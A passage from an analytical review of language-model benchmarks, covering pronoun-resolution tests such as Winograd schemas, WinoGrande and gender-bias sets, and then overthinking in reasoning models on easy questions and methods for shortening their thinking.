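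| Sentence structure | Daniel noticed that Peter had hurt himself. | Peter | "Himself" refers to the subject of its own clause |
| Recency | Daniel left at noon. Peter came at one. He was soaked. | Probably Peter | The text mentions Peter last |
| Knowledge of the world | The plumber rang the customer because he couldn't find the house. | The plumber | Customers know where they live |

The first three cues usually rule a candidate out, while recency and knowledge of the world only make one candidate more likely.

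The S1-Bench example, "My computer is broken, and I need to fix it", requires none of them. "Computer" is the only noun, so a program that always returned the first noun, or the last, would get the question right. A correct answer shows little more than that the model read the sentence and understood the question. (The pronoun tasks in bAbI are nearly as easy.)

Zhang and colleagues don't allow ambiguous questions in S1-Bench, so its pronoun questions are likely to use sentences with only one noun the pronoun could refer to. A second noun can easily create ambiguity. In "My printer won't work with my computer, and I need to fix it", for example, "it" could refer to either device.

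### Winograd schemas

Hector Levesque proposed a harder pronoun test in 2010. He wanted an alternative to the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass as a person in a typed conversation. A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ in only a word or two, where the change flips the answer. It is named after Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis contained the first example. The best-known pair is about a trophy:

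- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large.
- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too small.

An object doesn't fit in a container if the object is too large or the container is too small. "It" therefore refers to the trophy in the first sentence and the suitcase in the second. Most readers work this out without noticing that "it" could refer to either object.

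The pairing blocks many shortcuts. Both nouns are singular things, so gender and number don't help, and the structure and word order are the same in both sentences. Any rule that ignores the swapped word gives the same answer to both sentences and so gets only one right. For example, a program that always picks the most recent noun answers "suitcase" twice. The test uses one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, so all such rules have an expected score of 50%.

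Pairing doesn't block shortcuts that use the swapped word. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) gives two examples that Levesque's rules exclude. In "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant", "they" can only mean the women, because pills can't be pregnant. The other example is a sentence about a racecar passing a school bus because "it was going so fast". The word "fast" often occurs near "racecar" in text, so a program could match the two without understanding the scene.

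Such associations are hard to avoid. One analysis found that simple word patterns were enough to answer 37 of the 273 sentences in the standard set. In one of them, a tree crashes through a roof and the owner has to get "it" repaired. People talk about repairing roofs much more often than about repairing trees.

Good schemas are also slow to write. Ernest Davis, who wrote most of the original collection, managed about three an hour. The published set has fewer than 300 sentences.

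### How models overtook the test

In 2016, six systems entered the only competition based on the challenge. The qualifying round used 60 pronoun questions, mostly taken from published texts rather than written in pairs. The best system scored 58%. In May 2019, a language model with extra training on pronoun questions reached 72.5% on the standard schemas, and by November another had reached 90.1%.

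The system with 90.1% came from Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019), in *WinoGrande*, who doubted that such scores reflected common sense. They paid online workers to write about 77,000 questions in pairs. Other workers checked the questions, and about 53,000 passed. Sakaguchi and colleagues then removed predictable questions with an algorithm called AFLite:

1. They trained RoBERTa on 6,000 of the questions and set those aside. They used it to convert each of the other 47,000 into a list of numbers.
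2. They trained 64 very simple classifiers, each on a random 10,000 questions, to predict the answers from these numbers. Each classifier then predicted the answers to the questions it hadn't trained on.
3. For each question, they calculated the share of predictions that were correct.
4. They removed the 500 most predictable questions among those with a share of at least 75%, and repeated the process until fewer than 500 qualified.

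This left 12,282 questions. (The full release has about 44,000 because it includes the removed questions for extra training.) In one removed pair, a monkey loves playing with balls but ignores blocks because he finds "them" exciting in one question and dull in the other. A model can answer by matching the positive word "exciting" with "loved" and the negative word "dull" with "ignored". This isn't obviously cheating, since people also expect a monkey to love exciting toys, but a model that only matches positive with positive would fail on questions that break the pattern.

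People scored 94.0% on the filtered questions. The best models scored between 59.4% and 79.1%, depending on how many examples they were trained on. The selection process widened this gap. It raised the human score because a question passed the workers' check only if most of them answered it correctly. It also lowered the model scores because AFLite removed questions that were easy to predict from the representations of RoBERTa, one of the models tested.

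The filter also removed just one sentence from some pairs. About a third of the remaining questions have no partner, so a rule like "pick the most recent noun" is no longer guaranteed to score 50% on them. By 2023, GPT-4 scored 87.5% on WinoGrande with a few examples in the prompt.

### Why high scores did not prove common sense

Kocijan and colleagues, including Davis and another organiser of the challenge, accept that models have largely beaten it. They argue that it met its goals of being easy for people and easy to mark, but not its third goal of being an adequate test of common sense.

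They argue in part that the test is flawed, citing Elazar and colleagues (2021), who attributed the apparent progress to lax scoring, leftover word associations and answers leaking from the training data. When Elazar and colleagues corrected for these problems, the scores of existing models dropped significantly.

The more general argument, which would apply even to a flawless set of schemas, is that a program can solve a problem differently from people. People seem to use common sense to resolve these pronouns, so Levesque and his colleagues had assumed that a program would need it too. A person can use the fact that large objects don't fit in small containers to understand a story, load a van or program a robot, but a model trained on pronoun questions may apply it only to the trophy sentence.

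Several researchers had warned of this from the start. Ed Hovy said in 2011 that a smart graduate student could probably find a way to solve the challenge. As a graduate student, Vid Kocijan built the first system that did much better than chance.

The argument is convincing about what a score can prove, but it doesn't show that current models lack common sense. Elazar and colleagues analyzed models with special training for the task. Today's general models answer pronoun questions without that training, and they also do many of the other tasks the review proposes as better evidence, such as answering free-form questions about long documents.

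### Reworded and newly collected sentences

If a model understands a sentence, rewording it should make little difference to the model's answer. *WinoWhat* (Gevers, De Marez and colleagues, 2025) reworded the 1,267 questions in WinoGrande's validation set so that the missing noun came last. For example, the trophy sentence could become "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase, and the thing that is too large is the ___". The paper also reworded 100 of the original Winograd sentences. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for four of the models, where guessing would score 50%.

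| Model | WinoGrande, original | WinoGrande, reworded | Winograd, original | Winograd, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 65B | 77 | 67 | 91 | 68 |
| Llama 2 70B | 78 | 70 | 88 | 66 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 74 | 68 | 86 | 58 |
| OPT 66B | 69 | 58 | 82 | 58 |

Every model did worse on the reworded WinoGrande questions. Memorisation probably explains part of the larger drop on the Winograd sentences, many of which have been online for years. One large collection of training text contains 58% of them. It explains much less of the drop on WinoGrande. Llama 1's training data included only 22 of the validation questions, and the model did not do significantly better on those. The Pythia models' training data included none of the validation questions, but these models still did worse after the rewording.

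But the scoring method changed along with the wording. For the original sentences, Gevers and colleagues filled in each noun in turn and compared the probabilities the model gave the rest of the sentence. In the reworded sentences nothing follows the noun, so they compared the probabilities of the nouns themselves. This favors short, common nouns over long, rare ones, whatever the sentence means. Gevers and colleagues suspect that the new method measures coreference better, but the experiment can't separate the effect of the method from the effect of the wording.

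WinoGrande also has faulty questions. Gevers and colleagues discarded 82 of the validation questions, about 6%, for problems such as bad grammar or answers that word associations give away. *Estonian WinoGrande Dataset* (2025) lists further complaints, including sentences that reveal the answer and others that are hard to understand. Small differences between high-scoring models therefore mean little.

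Translation can add cues that reveal the answer. In French, "trophée" is masculine and "valise" (suitcase) is feminine, so the pronoun's gender shows which noun it refers to in the trophy sentence. Translators of the original schemas into French and Portuguese had to change some sentences for this reason, and the Portuguese team dropped eight.

Sentences from real conversations avoid many of the problems of artificial ones. Hartmann (2026, *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*) collected 174 uses of "they" and its other forms from Reddit. The task was to classify each one as plural, generic ("any expert worth their salt") or about one specific person ("our lawyer and their trainees"). Number is a weak cue because the same word can be singular or plural. In one example, somebody complains that "them" post on social media but don't answer email, and a reader can tell only from an earlier comment that "them"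 is a single artist.

Kimi K3, the best of more than 40 model configurations, got 94.5% right. A majority vote of the 73 human annotators, who each labelled 48 items, got 86.2%, and the best annotator got 95.7%. Hartmann and a colleague with expertise in linguistics had labelled the set separately, with a kappa of 0.83, which means they agreed on about 89% of the items if the three labels were equally common. Kimi K3 therefore matched the reference labels about as well as one expert matches another, so a higher score would be hard to interpret.

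Language models are less dominant when they have to find every expression in a document and group those that refer to the same thing. Hartmann describes a 2025 competition on this fuller task in which specialised systems clearly beat those based on large language models. One specialised system processed its data in 16 minutes, while a language model took about a day and a half. Porada found that different coreference benchmarks define the task differently and rank models differently, so a model that scores well on one kind of pronoun question may not do well on another.

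### Swapping "he" and "she"

The same kind of sentence can measure gender bias with a small change. Two sets from 2018, Winogender and WinoBias, refer to people by occupation and vary the pronoun. In one Winogender sentence, a surgeon operates on a child, and "his tumor had grown over time". The pronoun refers to the child whether it is "his" or "her", but a model that associates surgeons with men may answer "the surgeon" for "his" and "the child" for "her".

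Winogender has 120 sentence templates, each mentioning two people. The second is either named by role, such as a patient, or called "someone", and the pronoun can be "he", "she" or "they", which makes 720 sentences. An evaluator can count how often a model's answer changes when only the pronoun changes.

The 3,160 sentences in WinoBias fall into two equal groups. In the pro-stereotypical group, the pronoun matches the gender that is more common in the occupation it refers to, as in "The farmer knows the editor because he likes the book". In the anti-stereotypical group it doesn't, as when "she" replaces "he" in that sentence. The bias score is the difference between the two:

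$$\text{gap}=\text{score}_{\text{pro}}-\text{score}_{\text{anti}}$$

Suppose a model follows the stereotype in 20% of the sentences and answers correctly in the rest. It scores 100% on the sentences where the stereotype gives the right answer and 80% on those where it gives the wrong one, so its gap is 20 points, although its overall accuracy is 90%. The systems available in 2018 had gaps of up to 21.1 F1 points.

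Recent results come mostly from small or older models. *No LLM is Free From Bias* (2025) reports how often four small models gave male or female answers to WinoBias prompts. With two worked examples, one 7-billion-parameter model gave male answers to 56% of one type of prompt and female answers to 35%. With four examples, the figures were 29% and 64%. The preference reversed with two more examples, so a result from a single prompt is weak evidence of a stable bias.

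*The Confidence Trap* (2026) measures calibration, or how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Most of the small open models it covers were worse calibrated for female pronouns than for male ones, and Gemma 2 9B had the largest difference. Such a model could choose the right pronoun equally often for men and women, but its confidence would be less useful for spotting its mistakes about women.

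Shore, Scheinberg and colleagues (2025), in *Correct-Detect*, found a gap between male and female sentences even when everyone in a sentence has the same gender, so gender can't help identify the right person. GPT-4o picked the expected person with full confidence in 52.3% of the male sentences and 34.9% of the female ones. The figures were 47.9% and 29.3% for Llama 3.1 70B, and 52.9% and 49.1% for people. An answer of "probably Chloe" counted as wrong, so the models may have hedged more about women rather than chosen the wrong person more often.

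Winogender and WinoBias have been public since 2018, and *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) warns that large models may have memorised Winogender. New sentences with the same design would measure current models better.

### Pronouns with no settled answer

A good reader notices when a sentence doesn't contain enough information to tell what a pronoun refers to. Shore and colleagues tested models on AmbiCoref, which has 962 sentences with a clearly preferred answer and 968 without one. In "Matthew emailed Joshua because he wanted to ask a question", "he" is most likely Matthew. In "The sister-in-law texted Amanda because she is moving abroad soon", either woman could be moving.

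The table shows how often each model named the expected person in the clear sentences, and how often it called the unclear ones ambiguous.

| Who answered, and how | Clear sentences answered correctly | Unclear sentences called ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| People | 76.8% | 78.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, plain question | 90.3% | 3.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, told to reason about ambiguity step by step | 42.9% | 75.2% |
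| GPT-4o, plain question | 87.7% | 22.9% |
| GPT-4o, told to answer "Ambiguous" if it finds the question ambiguous | 41.9% | 83.4% |
| GPT-4o, told to wait and consider whether the context is enough | 5.2% | 99.6% |
| o3, told to answer "Ambiguous" if it finds the question ambiguous | 41.6% | 73.2% |

GPT-4o and Llama usually answered a plain question by naming someone, even when the sentence gave no reason to. When an instruction mentioned ambiguity, GPT-4o reported it in nearly every sentence, including clear ones. Shore and colleagues conclude that models can identify a pronoun's referent or detect ambiguity, but can't do both at once.

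GPT-4o could still partly tell the two kinds of sentence apart. With the simplest instruction about ambiguity, it answered 41.9% of the clear sentences correctly, so it called at most 58.1% of them ambiguous. It called 83.4% of the unclear ones ambiguous, which is at least 25 points more. The instruction seems to have made the model answer "Ambiguous" far too often without removing its ability to distinguish the two.

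The comparison with people is less fair than it looks, because people could answer "probably" and the models in the table could not. People chose from five answers, including "probably" for each name. "Probably Matthew" counted as correct in a clear sentence and as noticing the ambiguity in an unclear one. Someone who always answered "probably", with the right name in the clear sentences, would have scored 100% in both columns.

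Better evidence comes from a test that did give the models the same five options. People agreed with each other much less on the unclear sentences (identical answers 9% of the time) than on the clear ones (22%). GPT-4o's answers to repeated questions were almost as consistent on the unclear sentences (40%) as on the clear ones (43%).

The wording of the question had a large effect even when it didn't mention ambiguity. Llama 3.1 answered correctly for 90.3% of the unambiguous sentences when the question used ordinary words, such as asking who wanted to ask a question. Its accuracy was only 39.5% when the question was "Who is he referring to?", often because it treated the question as being about a famous person or a literary character. A low score on a pronoun test can therefore result from how the question is worded rather than from difficulty with the pronoun.

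Newer models may handle unclear references better. *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?* (2026) covers deictic words, such as "this" and "there", whose meaning depends on the situation. In one of its tests, Gemini 3 Pro's balanced accuracy, which gives each class of answer equal weight, was 96.5% with little thinking and 94.1% with a lot, a difference that was not statistically significant. The smaller Gemini 3 Flash scored between 82% and 89%.

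*Knowing but Not Showing* (2026), which covers questions in general, reports that models can often identify an ambiguous question when told to judge it, but rarely ask the user to clarify it. Supplying extra documents made them even less likely to ask. The paper suggests that models rarely ask because training doesn't reward expressing doubt, an explanation similar to Kalai and colleagues' argument about guessing.

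When a reference is unclear, people often wait to see whether the conversation will clear it up instead of asking. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) found only one case in a set of human dialogues where a clarification question came close to addressing an unclear reference. In one of the same situations, a model immediately asked which of two things "the previous one" meant. A test that gives credit only for asking would mark down the ordinary human behaviour of waiting.

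### What a correct answer shows

When a sentence has only one noun that the pronoun could refer to, a correct answer shows that the model can connect a pronoun to something in the sentence. A wrong answer is more informative, because the model can't have confused that noun with another candidate. When there are two candidates and only one matches the pronoun's gender or number, a correct answer is some evidence that the model uses grammar, although a guess would be right half the time.

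A guess on a single sentence from a Winograd schema is right half the time. As with asking a two-option question in both orders, it helps to use both sentences and give credit only if both answers are right. A model that correctly resolves half of the pairs and always picks the first noun in the rest scores 75% on single sentences but 50% on pairs. A model that only guesses has about a one in a million chance of getting ten pairs completely right.

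The pairs also have to be new, since a model may remember the answers to familiar ones, such as that the trophy is too large and the suitcase too small. Success on many new pairs in which word associations don't give away the answer shows that a model can use facts about size, motives or events to choose between two nouns. An evaluator could test whether it can use the same facts elsewhere by giving it a different task, such as planning how to pack a suitcase.

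## How reasoning models behave across the categories

On S1-Bench, the 28 reasoning models that Zhang and colleagues tested wrote 13.8 times as many tokens per answer as the validators. On English instruction-following questions, the ratio was 82.1. The average answer lengths do not support the impression these ratios give that simple instructions are by far the strongest trigger of overthinking.

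| Category | Validators, English | Reasoning models, English | Ratio | Validators, Chinese | Reasoning models, Chinese | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 74.6 | 713.8 | 9.6 | 48.3 | 620.1 | 12.8 |
| Knowledge | 41.6 | 665.2 | 16.0 | 37.7 | 484.2 | 12.8 |
| Instruction following | 8.2 | 673.1 | 82.1 | 11.8 | 588.3 | 49.9 |
| Analysis | 53.5 | 538.0 | 10.1 | 30.1 | 445.2 | 14.8 |
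| All questions | 49.5 | 634.0 | 12.8 | 33.8 | 516.7 | 15.3 |

The ratio of 82.1 on English instructions is so high because the validators averaged only 8.2 tokens. A conventional model asked to output "7" four times, for example, writes 7777 and stops. The reasoning models averaged 673 tokens, close to their averages on knowledge (665) and reasoning (714). If the validators had written as much on instructions as on knowledge questions, the ratio would have been about 16 for both.

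The difference in length between the reasoning models' answers and the validators' is more informative than the ratio. In English, the reasoning models wrote 639 more tokens than the validators on reasoning questions, 624 more on knowledge, 665 more on instructions and 485 more on analysis. They seem to write several hundred extra tokens whatever the question. The slightly larger difference on instructions comes from the s1.1 family and Light-R1-32B.

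How much a model writes depends more on its training than on its size. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, s1.1-32B and Light-R1-32B all started from 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models, but they averaged 430, 998 and 1,095 tokens respectively. On the easy half of OptimalThinkingBench, Aggarwal and colleagues found a wider range, from 154 thinking tokens for GPT-OSS-120B to 3,303 for Magistral Small, though the two models were almost equally accurate (97.1% and 95.7%).

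### Accuracy on S1-Bench

Most of the large reasoning models scored above 99%. One exception was Light-R1-32B, with 94.7%. At temperature 0 it scored only 85.8%, but every response in the correct format was correct, and the rest were malformed or endless.

Zhang and colleagues break accuracy down by category only for the three weakest models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, Nemotron-8B and s1.1-7B. These models averaged 88.1% on reasoning questions, 86.5% on analysis, 78.6% on instructions and 76.7% on knowledge.

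These figures are weak evidence about reasoning models in general. Many responses were malformed, and these may have been more common in some categories than in others. Guessing also raises the analysis score.

### The same model with thinking on and off

Zhang and colleagues conclude that reasoning models show "under-accuracy" on simple questions, based mainly on comparisons with conventional models. Switching thinking on and off in a single model is a better test of whether thinking itself lowers accuracy.

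On S1-Bench at temperature 0, Qwen3-1.7B scored 98.1% without thinking (eight wrong answers) and 99.5% with it (two wrong answers). This six-question difference is too small to establish that thinking helps, but it gives no sign that thinking hurts. With thinking on, the five larger Qwen3 models missed at most one question each.

OptimalThinkingBench has more questions and leaves more room for improvement. The table shows accuracy on its easy half, and the last column shows the change on the general questions alone, without the maths problems.

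| Model | Thinking off | Thinking on | Thinking tokens | Change on general questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 89.0% | 93.8% | 1,519 | +3.7 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 95.9% | 98.1% | 1,588 | +0.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 96.7% | 98.3% | 1,373 | +0.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.3% | 97.9% | 1,415 | −0.1 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 96.9% | 98.3% | 1,632 | +0.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.4% | 99.3% | 706 | – |

All six models scored higher overall with thinking on, but much of the gain comes from maths. The overall scores appear to give the 133 maths problems as much weight as the 1,327 general questions. If every question counted equally, Qwen3-8B, which scored 96.3% on the general questions, would have needed more than 100% on the maths to reach its overall score of 98.1%. On the general questions, thinking helped the smallest model and made almost no difference to the larger ones, which still wrote up to 950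 thinking tokens per question.

Small average changes can hide losses on individual questions. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) counts both gains and losses on 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test, which are hard for people but which leading models almost always get right. With thinking, GPT-5 gained 38 correct answers and lost 3. Claude Opus 4 gained 33 and lost 7, and nearly all its improvement was in logical reasoning rather than reading comprehension.

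Thinking is less helpful for strict format constraints. On IFEval, Senthil Kumar found that it turned 8.3% of Qwen3-1.7B's prompts from fail to pass and 11.8% from pass to fail. For Qwen3-14B, the figures were 4.8% and 5.4%. The lenient judge in S1-Bench wouldn't detect most of these new failures.

Thinking can also fail to help when a model is very small and the questions are too hard for it. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) tested Qwen3.5 models on difficult questions, including ones with images. The smallest, with 0.8 billion parameters, scored 25.2% with thinking off and 23.1% with it on, while the five larger models gained between 5 and 9 points.

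The on-off tests therefore contradict the claim that thinking generally makes models worse at easy questions. But some models trained to think do worse than the conventional models they started from. The tests can't rule out that the training caused this, because they use the same weights whether thinking is on or off.

### Other explanations for the weak models

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and Qwen3-1.7B are about the same size. At temperature 0, the DeepSeek model scored 76.5% on S1-Bench with an average of 474 tokens, while Qwen3-1.7B scored 99.5% with an average of 579, so long thinking in a small model is evidently not enough to cause the errors.

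The base model is a more likely cause. DeepSeek built its 1.5-billion- and 7-billion-parameter Qwen versions from Qwen2.5-Math, but built the 8-billion- and 14-billion-parameter versions from general models. It trained all four on the same 800,000 examples. On S1-Bench, the two built from the maths model scored 81.5% and 95.2%, while the two built from general models scored 97.4% and 99.6%. The higher-scoring models are also larger, but the gap between the 7-billion and 8-billion models is hard to attribute to size.

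In OptimalThinkingBench, DeepSeek's reasoning version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 91.5%, almost eleven points above the maths model it came from (80.7%) and about two points below the general Qwen2.5-7B (93.6%). The gain over the maths model probably isn't limited to maths problems, because the reasoning model scored 85.1% on the general questions alone. The maths model averaged 80.7% over the maths and general halves together, so as a maths specialist it presumably scored below 85.1% on the general half.

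A maths base model can't explain the low scores of s1.1-7B and Nemotron-8B, because their developers started from Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, two of the S1-Bench validators. s1.1-7B scored low mostly because it repeats its end markers. It learned to think from only 1,000 examples, but s1.1-32B learned from the same examples and scored 99.5%.

Nemotron-8B left out the end marker in 15% of its responses. Its score stayed at 86% even when malformed responses could count as correct, so it also gave many wrong answers. It skipped the thinking in 26% of its responses. Comparing its accuracy with and without thinking on the same questions would help show whether the thinking or the training causes the errors.

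### Simple counting with distractors

Questions with misleading material provide clear evidence that more thinking can lower accuracy on an easy task. For *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) wrote questions that begin with a statement such as "You have an apple and an orange" and end by asking how many fruits there are. The answer is always 2. Each question has one to five distractors in between, which are either statements with numbers and probabilities or snippets of Python code. There were 2,500 questions with each kind of distractor.

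The researchers varied the amount of thinking in two ways. In the controlled test, they either asked for a certain amount in the prompt, using phrases like "think harder" and a token budget, or used the model's own low, medium and high settings. In the natural test, each model answered every question five times without a budget, and the researchers ranked the five answers by length.

Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no thinking. As it thought for longer, its accuracy fell to around 85 to 90% with the numerical distractors and to about 80% in the controlled test with code. In their written reasoning, the models tended to consider the simple answer, then return to the distractors and try to use every piece of information in the prompt.

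DeepSeek-R1 had the largest drop in accuracy. With five numerical distractors, about 70% of its shortest answers were correct but only 30% of its longest. That result comes from the natural test, where difficulty with a question could have caused the longer answers instead of resulting from them. DeepSeek-R1 showed no such drop in the controlled test. The results for Claude Opus 4 are stronger evidence because its accuracy fell in both tests.

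More thinking did not hurt every model. In the controlled test, OpenAI's o3 stayed fairly stable with numerical distractors and became more accurate with code distractors. But it struggled when a question resembled a famous puzzle. One prompt says that in a room of *n* people there's a 50.7% chance that two share a birthday, then asks how many rooms there are. The answer is 1, but models often recognised the birthday paradox and tried to solve it. Adding distractors made o3 more accurate, apparently because they made the puzzle harder to recognise.

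Gema and colleagues found no comparable decline on ordinary arithmetic sets such as GSM8K and MultiArith. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) also ranked answers by length, but on other tasks. Without distractors, longer answers were less accurate on two benchmarks and more accurate on two. With distractors, longer answers were less accurate for every model on every benchmark, but ranking by length again can't separate cause from effect.

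S1-Bench excludes traps, which make long thinking risky here. A counting question with a paragraph of irrelevant probabilities is more like the questions in *DNR Bench*, even though the counting is trivial.

### Where the extra tokens go

Most of the extra thinking on S1-Bench comes after the model has already found the answer. Zhang and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 divide each correct response into solution rounds, where a round ends whenever the model explicitly reaches the correct answer. They illustrate the method with a model solving "x plus 3 equals 8":

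1. It subtracts 3 from both sides and gets 5.
2. It puts 5 back into the equation and confirms that the sum is 8.
3. It takes 3 away from 8 as "another way" and gets 5 again.
4. It wonders whether the question could mean something else, decides that it can't, and states the answer.

The first round was of similar length in all the reasoning models and made up only a small part of their thinking, so the large differences between them come mainly from how many further rounds they write. The first round was still much longer than a validator's whole answer, which means the models are also slow to reach the answer the first time.

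Zhang and colleagues also report that thinking becomes more repetitive towards the end. They cut each response into 15 equal segments and measured how closely each one resembled the most similar earlier segment. Part of the increase comes from the measure itself. The last segment is compared with 14 earlier ones and the second with only one, so the highest similarity would tend to rise even if the model did not become more repetitive.

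Reasoning models typically check their answers repeatedly outside S1-Bench too. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* found self-correction in about 21 to 55% of responses from models trained to think, compared with 3 to 15% for similar models without that training. In *Path-Lock Expert* (2026), Qwen3-4B averaged 17 reflections per answer on multiple-choice science and maths questions with thinking on, and almost none with it off. Its accuracy was also higher with thinking on (90.3% against 84.5%), so checking can be useful.

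Checking becomes harmful when it replaces a correct answer with a wrong one. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) found that models often reach a correct answer long before they stop thinking, and that they abandon it more often on free-form questions than on multiple-choice ones, probably because a list of options limits which answers they can switch to. On an easy question in OptimalThinkingBench about who sang "Thank U, Next", one model identified Ariana Grande as the singer several times in its thinking but then answered Lady Gaga.

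A newer method measures where the useful thinking ends. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) cuts a model's thinking off after each step and has the model answer several times from that point. If *P*(*k*) is the accuracy after *k* of the *n* steps, *L*(*k*) is the number of thinking tokens up to there, and *k*\* is the earliest point with the highest accuracy, then

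$$\text{overthinking ratio}=\frac{L(n)-L(k^*)}{L(n)}\qquad\qquad\text{accuracy degradation}=P(k^*)-P(n)$$

If accuracy peaks at 100% after 150 tokens and the model continues to 600, the overthinking ratio is 75%. If accuracy has fallen to 90% by then, the accuracy degradation is 10 points. The method avoids comparing different responses, but the degradation can never be negative, because *k*\* is defined as the point of highest accuracy. With only a few answers at each point, chance alone would often produce some apparent degradation.

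### What triggers longer thinking

Aggarwal and colleagues found that models think much longer when the answer is a number, even for a factual question such as how many time zones Russia has. Multiple-choice and open-ended questions took about equally long. A likely explanation is that models do so much of their reasoning training on maths problems that a request for a number prompts them to calculate.

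Extra thinking made no statistically significant difference to accuracy for four of the five Qwen3 models. But it raised accuracy on numeric questions for all five, by between 0.9 and 4.5 points, and no other answer type had a gain for every model. The paper's claim that thinking brought no benefit in accuracy therefore goes slightly too far. The extra tokens may have helped a little, though the gain was small for all but the smallest model.

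Models also thought longer about engineering and economics than about history. The time they spent on a subject did not correlate significantly with their accuracy or with how much thinking helped.

The number of options has a more regular effect. Aggarwal and colleagues added irrelevant options to multiple-choice questions, up to a total of twelve. Across the five Qwen3 models, each added option increased thinking by about 42 tokens on average, and the increase was close to linear (*R*² = 0.94). At that rate, going from four options to twelve adds about 340 tokens without making the question any harder. Since 42 tokens is a sentence or two, the models may be considering each option in turn, even the irrelevant ones.

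### Calling a question easy

Reasoning models often begin by commenting on the difficulty of a question, with remarks like "that seems straightforward". Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify these remarks in answers to S1-Bench questions. All the models made such remarks to some extent. Qwen models tended to call the questions easy, while the smaller DeepSeek models gave more varied judgements and sometimes called them complex.

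In 18 of 23 models, responses that called the question easy were longer than the model's average, although recognising an easy question should shorten the thinking. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models doubt their first judgement and explore further. They also examined entropy in three models and found that it was higher in these responses, meaning that the model spread its probability more evenly over possible next tokens.

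The mix of questions, rather than self-doubt, could explain some of the extra length in responses that begin with "this is easy". Remarks about difficulty were most common on reasoning questions, which produce the longest responses, and less common on analysis questions, which produce the shortest. In English, this could account for at most about 80 tokens, the difference between the average for reasoning questions and the average for all questions. Models may also comment on difficulty more often in responses that are wordy throughout. Comparing responses to the same question with and without the remark would be a fairer test.

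A model's judgement of difficulty can also show up in its internal states. Zhang and colleagues trained a small classifier on the internal states of two DeepSeek models, recorded after the models had read a question but before they wrote anything. They trained it on easy questions from S1-Bench and hard ones from AIME, an American maths competition, then tested it on the five difficulty levels of MATH-500, another set of competition problems. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the classifier labelled 28% of the easiest problems and 91% of the hardest as difficult.

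That steady increase suggests that the internal states contain information about difficulty before the models start to think. The classifier may partly detect features that correlate with difficulty, such as longer questions or more mathematical notation. Whatever it detects, the models evidently make little use of it to decide when to stop thinking.

### Shortening the thinking

The simplest way to shorten a model's thinking is to tell it not to overthink. When Aggarwal and colleagues gave Qwen3 models this instruction, thinking on easy questions became 23% shorter with no loss of accuracy, but accuracy on hard questions dropped by 1.1 points. The common instruction to think step by step made thinking on easy questions about 10% longer.

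Developers can also train models to think less. One approach uses reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and gets rewards for good answers. ShorterBetter, Laser-D and TLMRE make the reward for a correct answer depend on its length. AdaptThink and AutoThink instead train the model to choose between thinking and answering directly. Zhang and colleagues tested all five on S1-Bench, using versions built from two small DeepSeek models.

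| Method | 1.5B: tokens | 1.5B: accuracy | 7B: tokens | 7B: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 489 | 81.5% | 454 | 95.2% |
| ShorterBetter | 143 | 86.7% | 163 | 97.2% |
| Laser-D | 353 | 85.6% | 351 | 97.3% |
| TLMRE | 185 | 87.2% | 270 | 97.4% |
| AdaptThink | 365 | 84.8% | 317 | 97.0% |
| AutoThink | 111 | 60.1% | 66 | 91.8% |

The three length-based methods shortened responses by 23 to 71% and raised accuracy at both model sizes. The higher accuracy may mean that the original thinking was harmful, but it could also come from the extra practice at answering correctly that these methods give the models. Shorter thinking could also prevent some endless responses, which lowered the original 1.5-billion-parameter model's score by up to 2.4 points.

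Such gains don't always carry over to harder problems. ShorterBetter lowered the smaller model's score on the 2024 AIME from 28.1% to 18.9%, but the larger model's score hardly changed. On the easy half of OptimalThinkingBench, the score of a 7-billion-parameter model labelled SB-DS, apparently a version of ShorterBetter, fell from 91.5% to 82.2%. It lost only 1.5 points on the general questions, so most of the drop must have come from the easy maths problems, where cutting steps is riskier.

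The two switching methods failed in opposite ways. AutoThink answered more than 90% of the S1-Bench questions without thinking, as it should, but the smaller version lost 21 points. That version may have been unreliable at answering directly, because DeepSeek had trained the original model to think before every answer.

AdaptThink kept its accuracy but often thought when it didn't need to. It skipped thinking on only about a quarter of the S1-Bench questions, compared with 77% of the much harder MATH-500 problems. It seems to have learned to recognise easy maths problems rather than easy questions in general. Aggarwal and colleagues saw the same limit on the easy half of OptimalThinkingBench, where AdaptThink cut thinking by 82% overall but by only 37% on the general questions.

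Another option is to leave the model unchanged and have a separate router decide when it should think. Aggarwal and colleagues tried this with Qwen3 models. On easy questions, average thinking fell from 1,544 tokens to 876, and accuracy fell from 97.0% to 95.9%. On the hard half, accuracy fell from 45.9% to 41.7%, so the router still had the model think on many easy questions and skip thinking on some hard ones.

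Comparing a model's accuracy with and without thinking can make switching between the two modes look better than it is. *Stable Adaptive Thinking via Advantage Shaping and Length-Aware Gradient Regulation* (2026) trained a model that answered up to 77.6% of MATH-500 problems without thinking, and those answers were more accurate than the ones it thought about. This would happen if the model simply answered the easy problems directly, so it doesn't show that thinking would have made those answers less accurate.

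Shim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When2Think*, tried to combine switching with a length-based reward that is stricter on easy problems. For each training problem, they first record how often a reference model succeeds and how many tokens it uses on average, *τ*. A correct answer with *T* tokens then earns a bonus in proportion to

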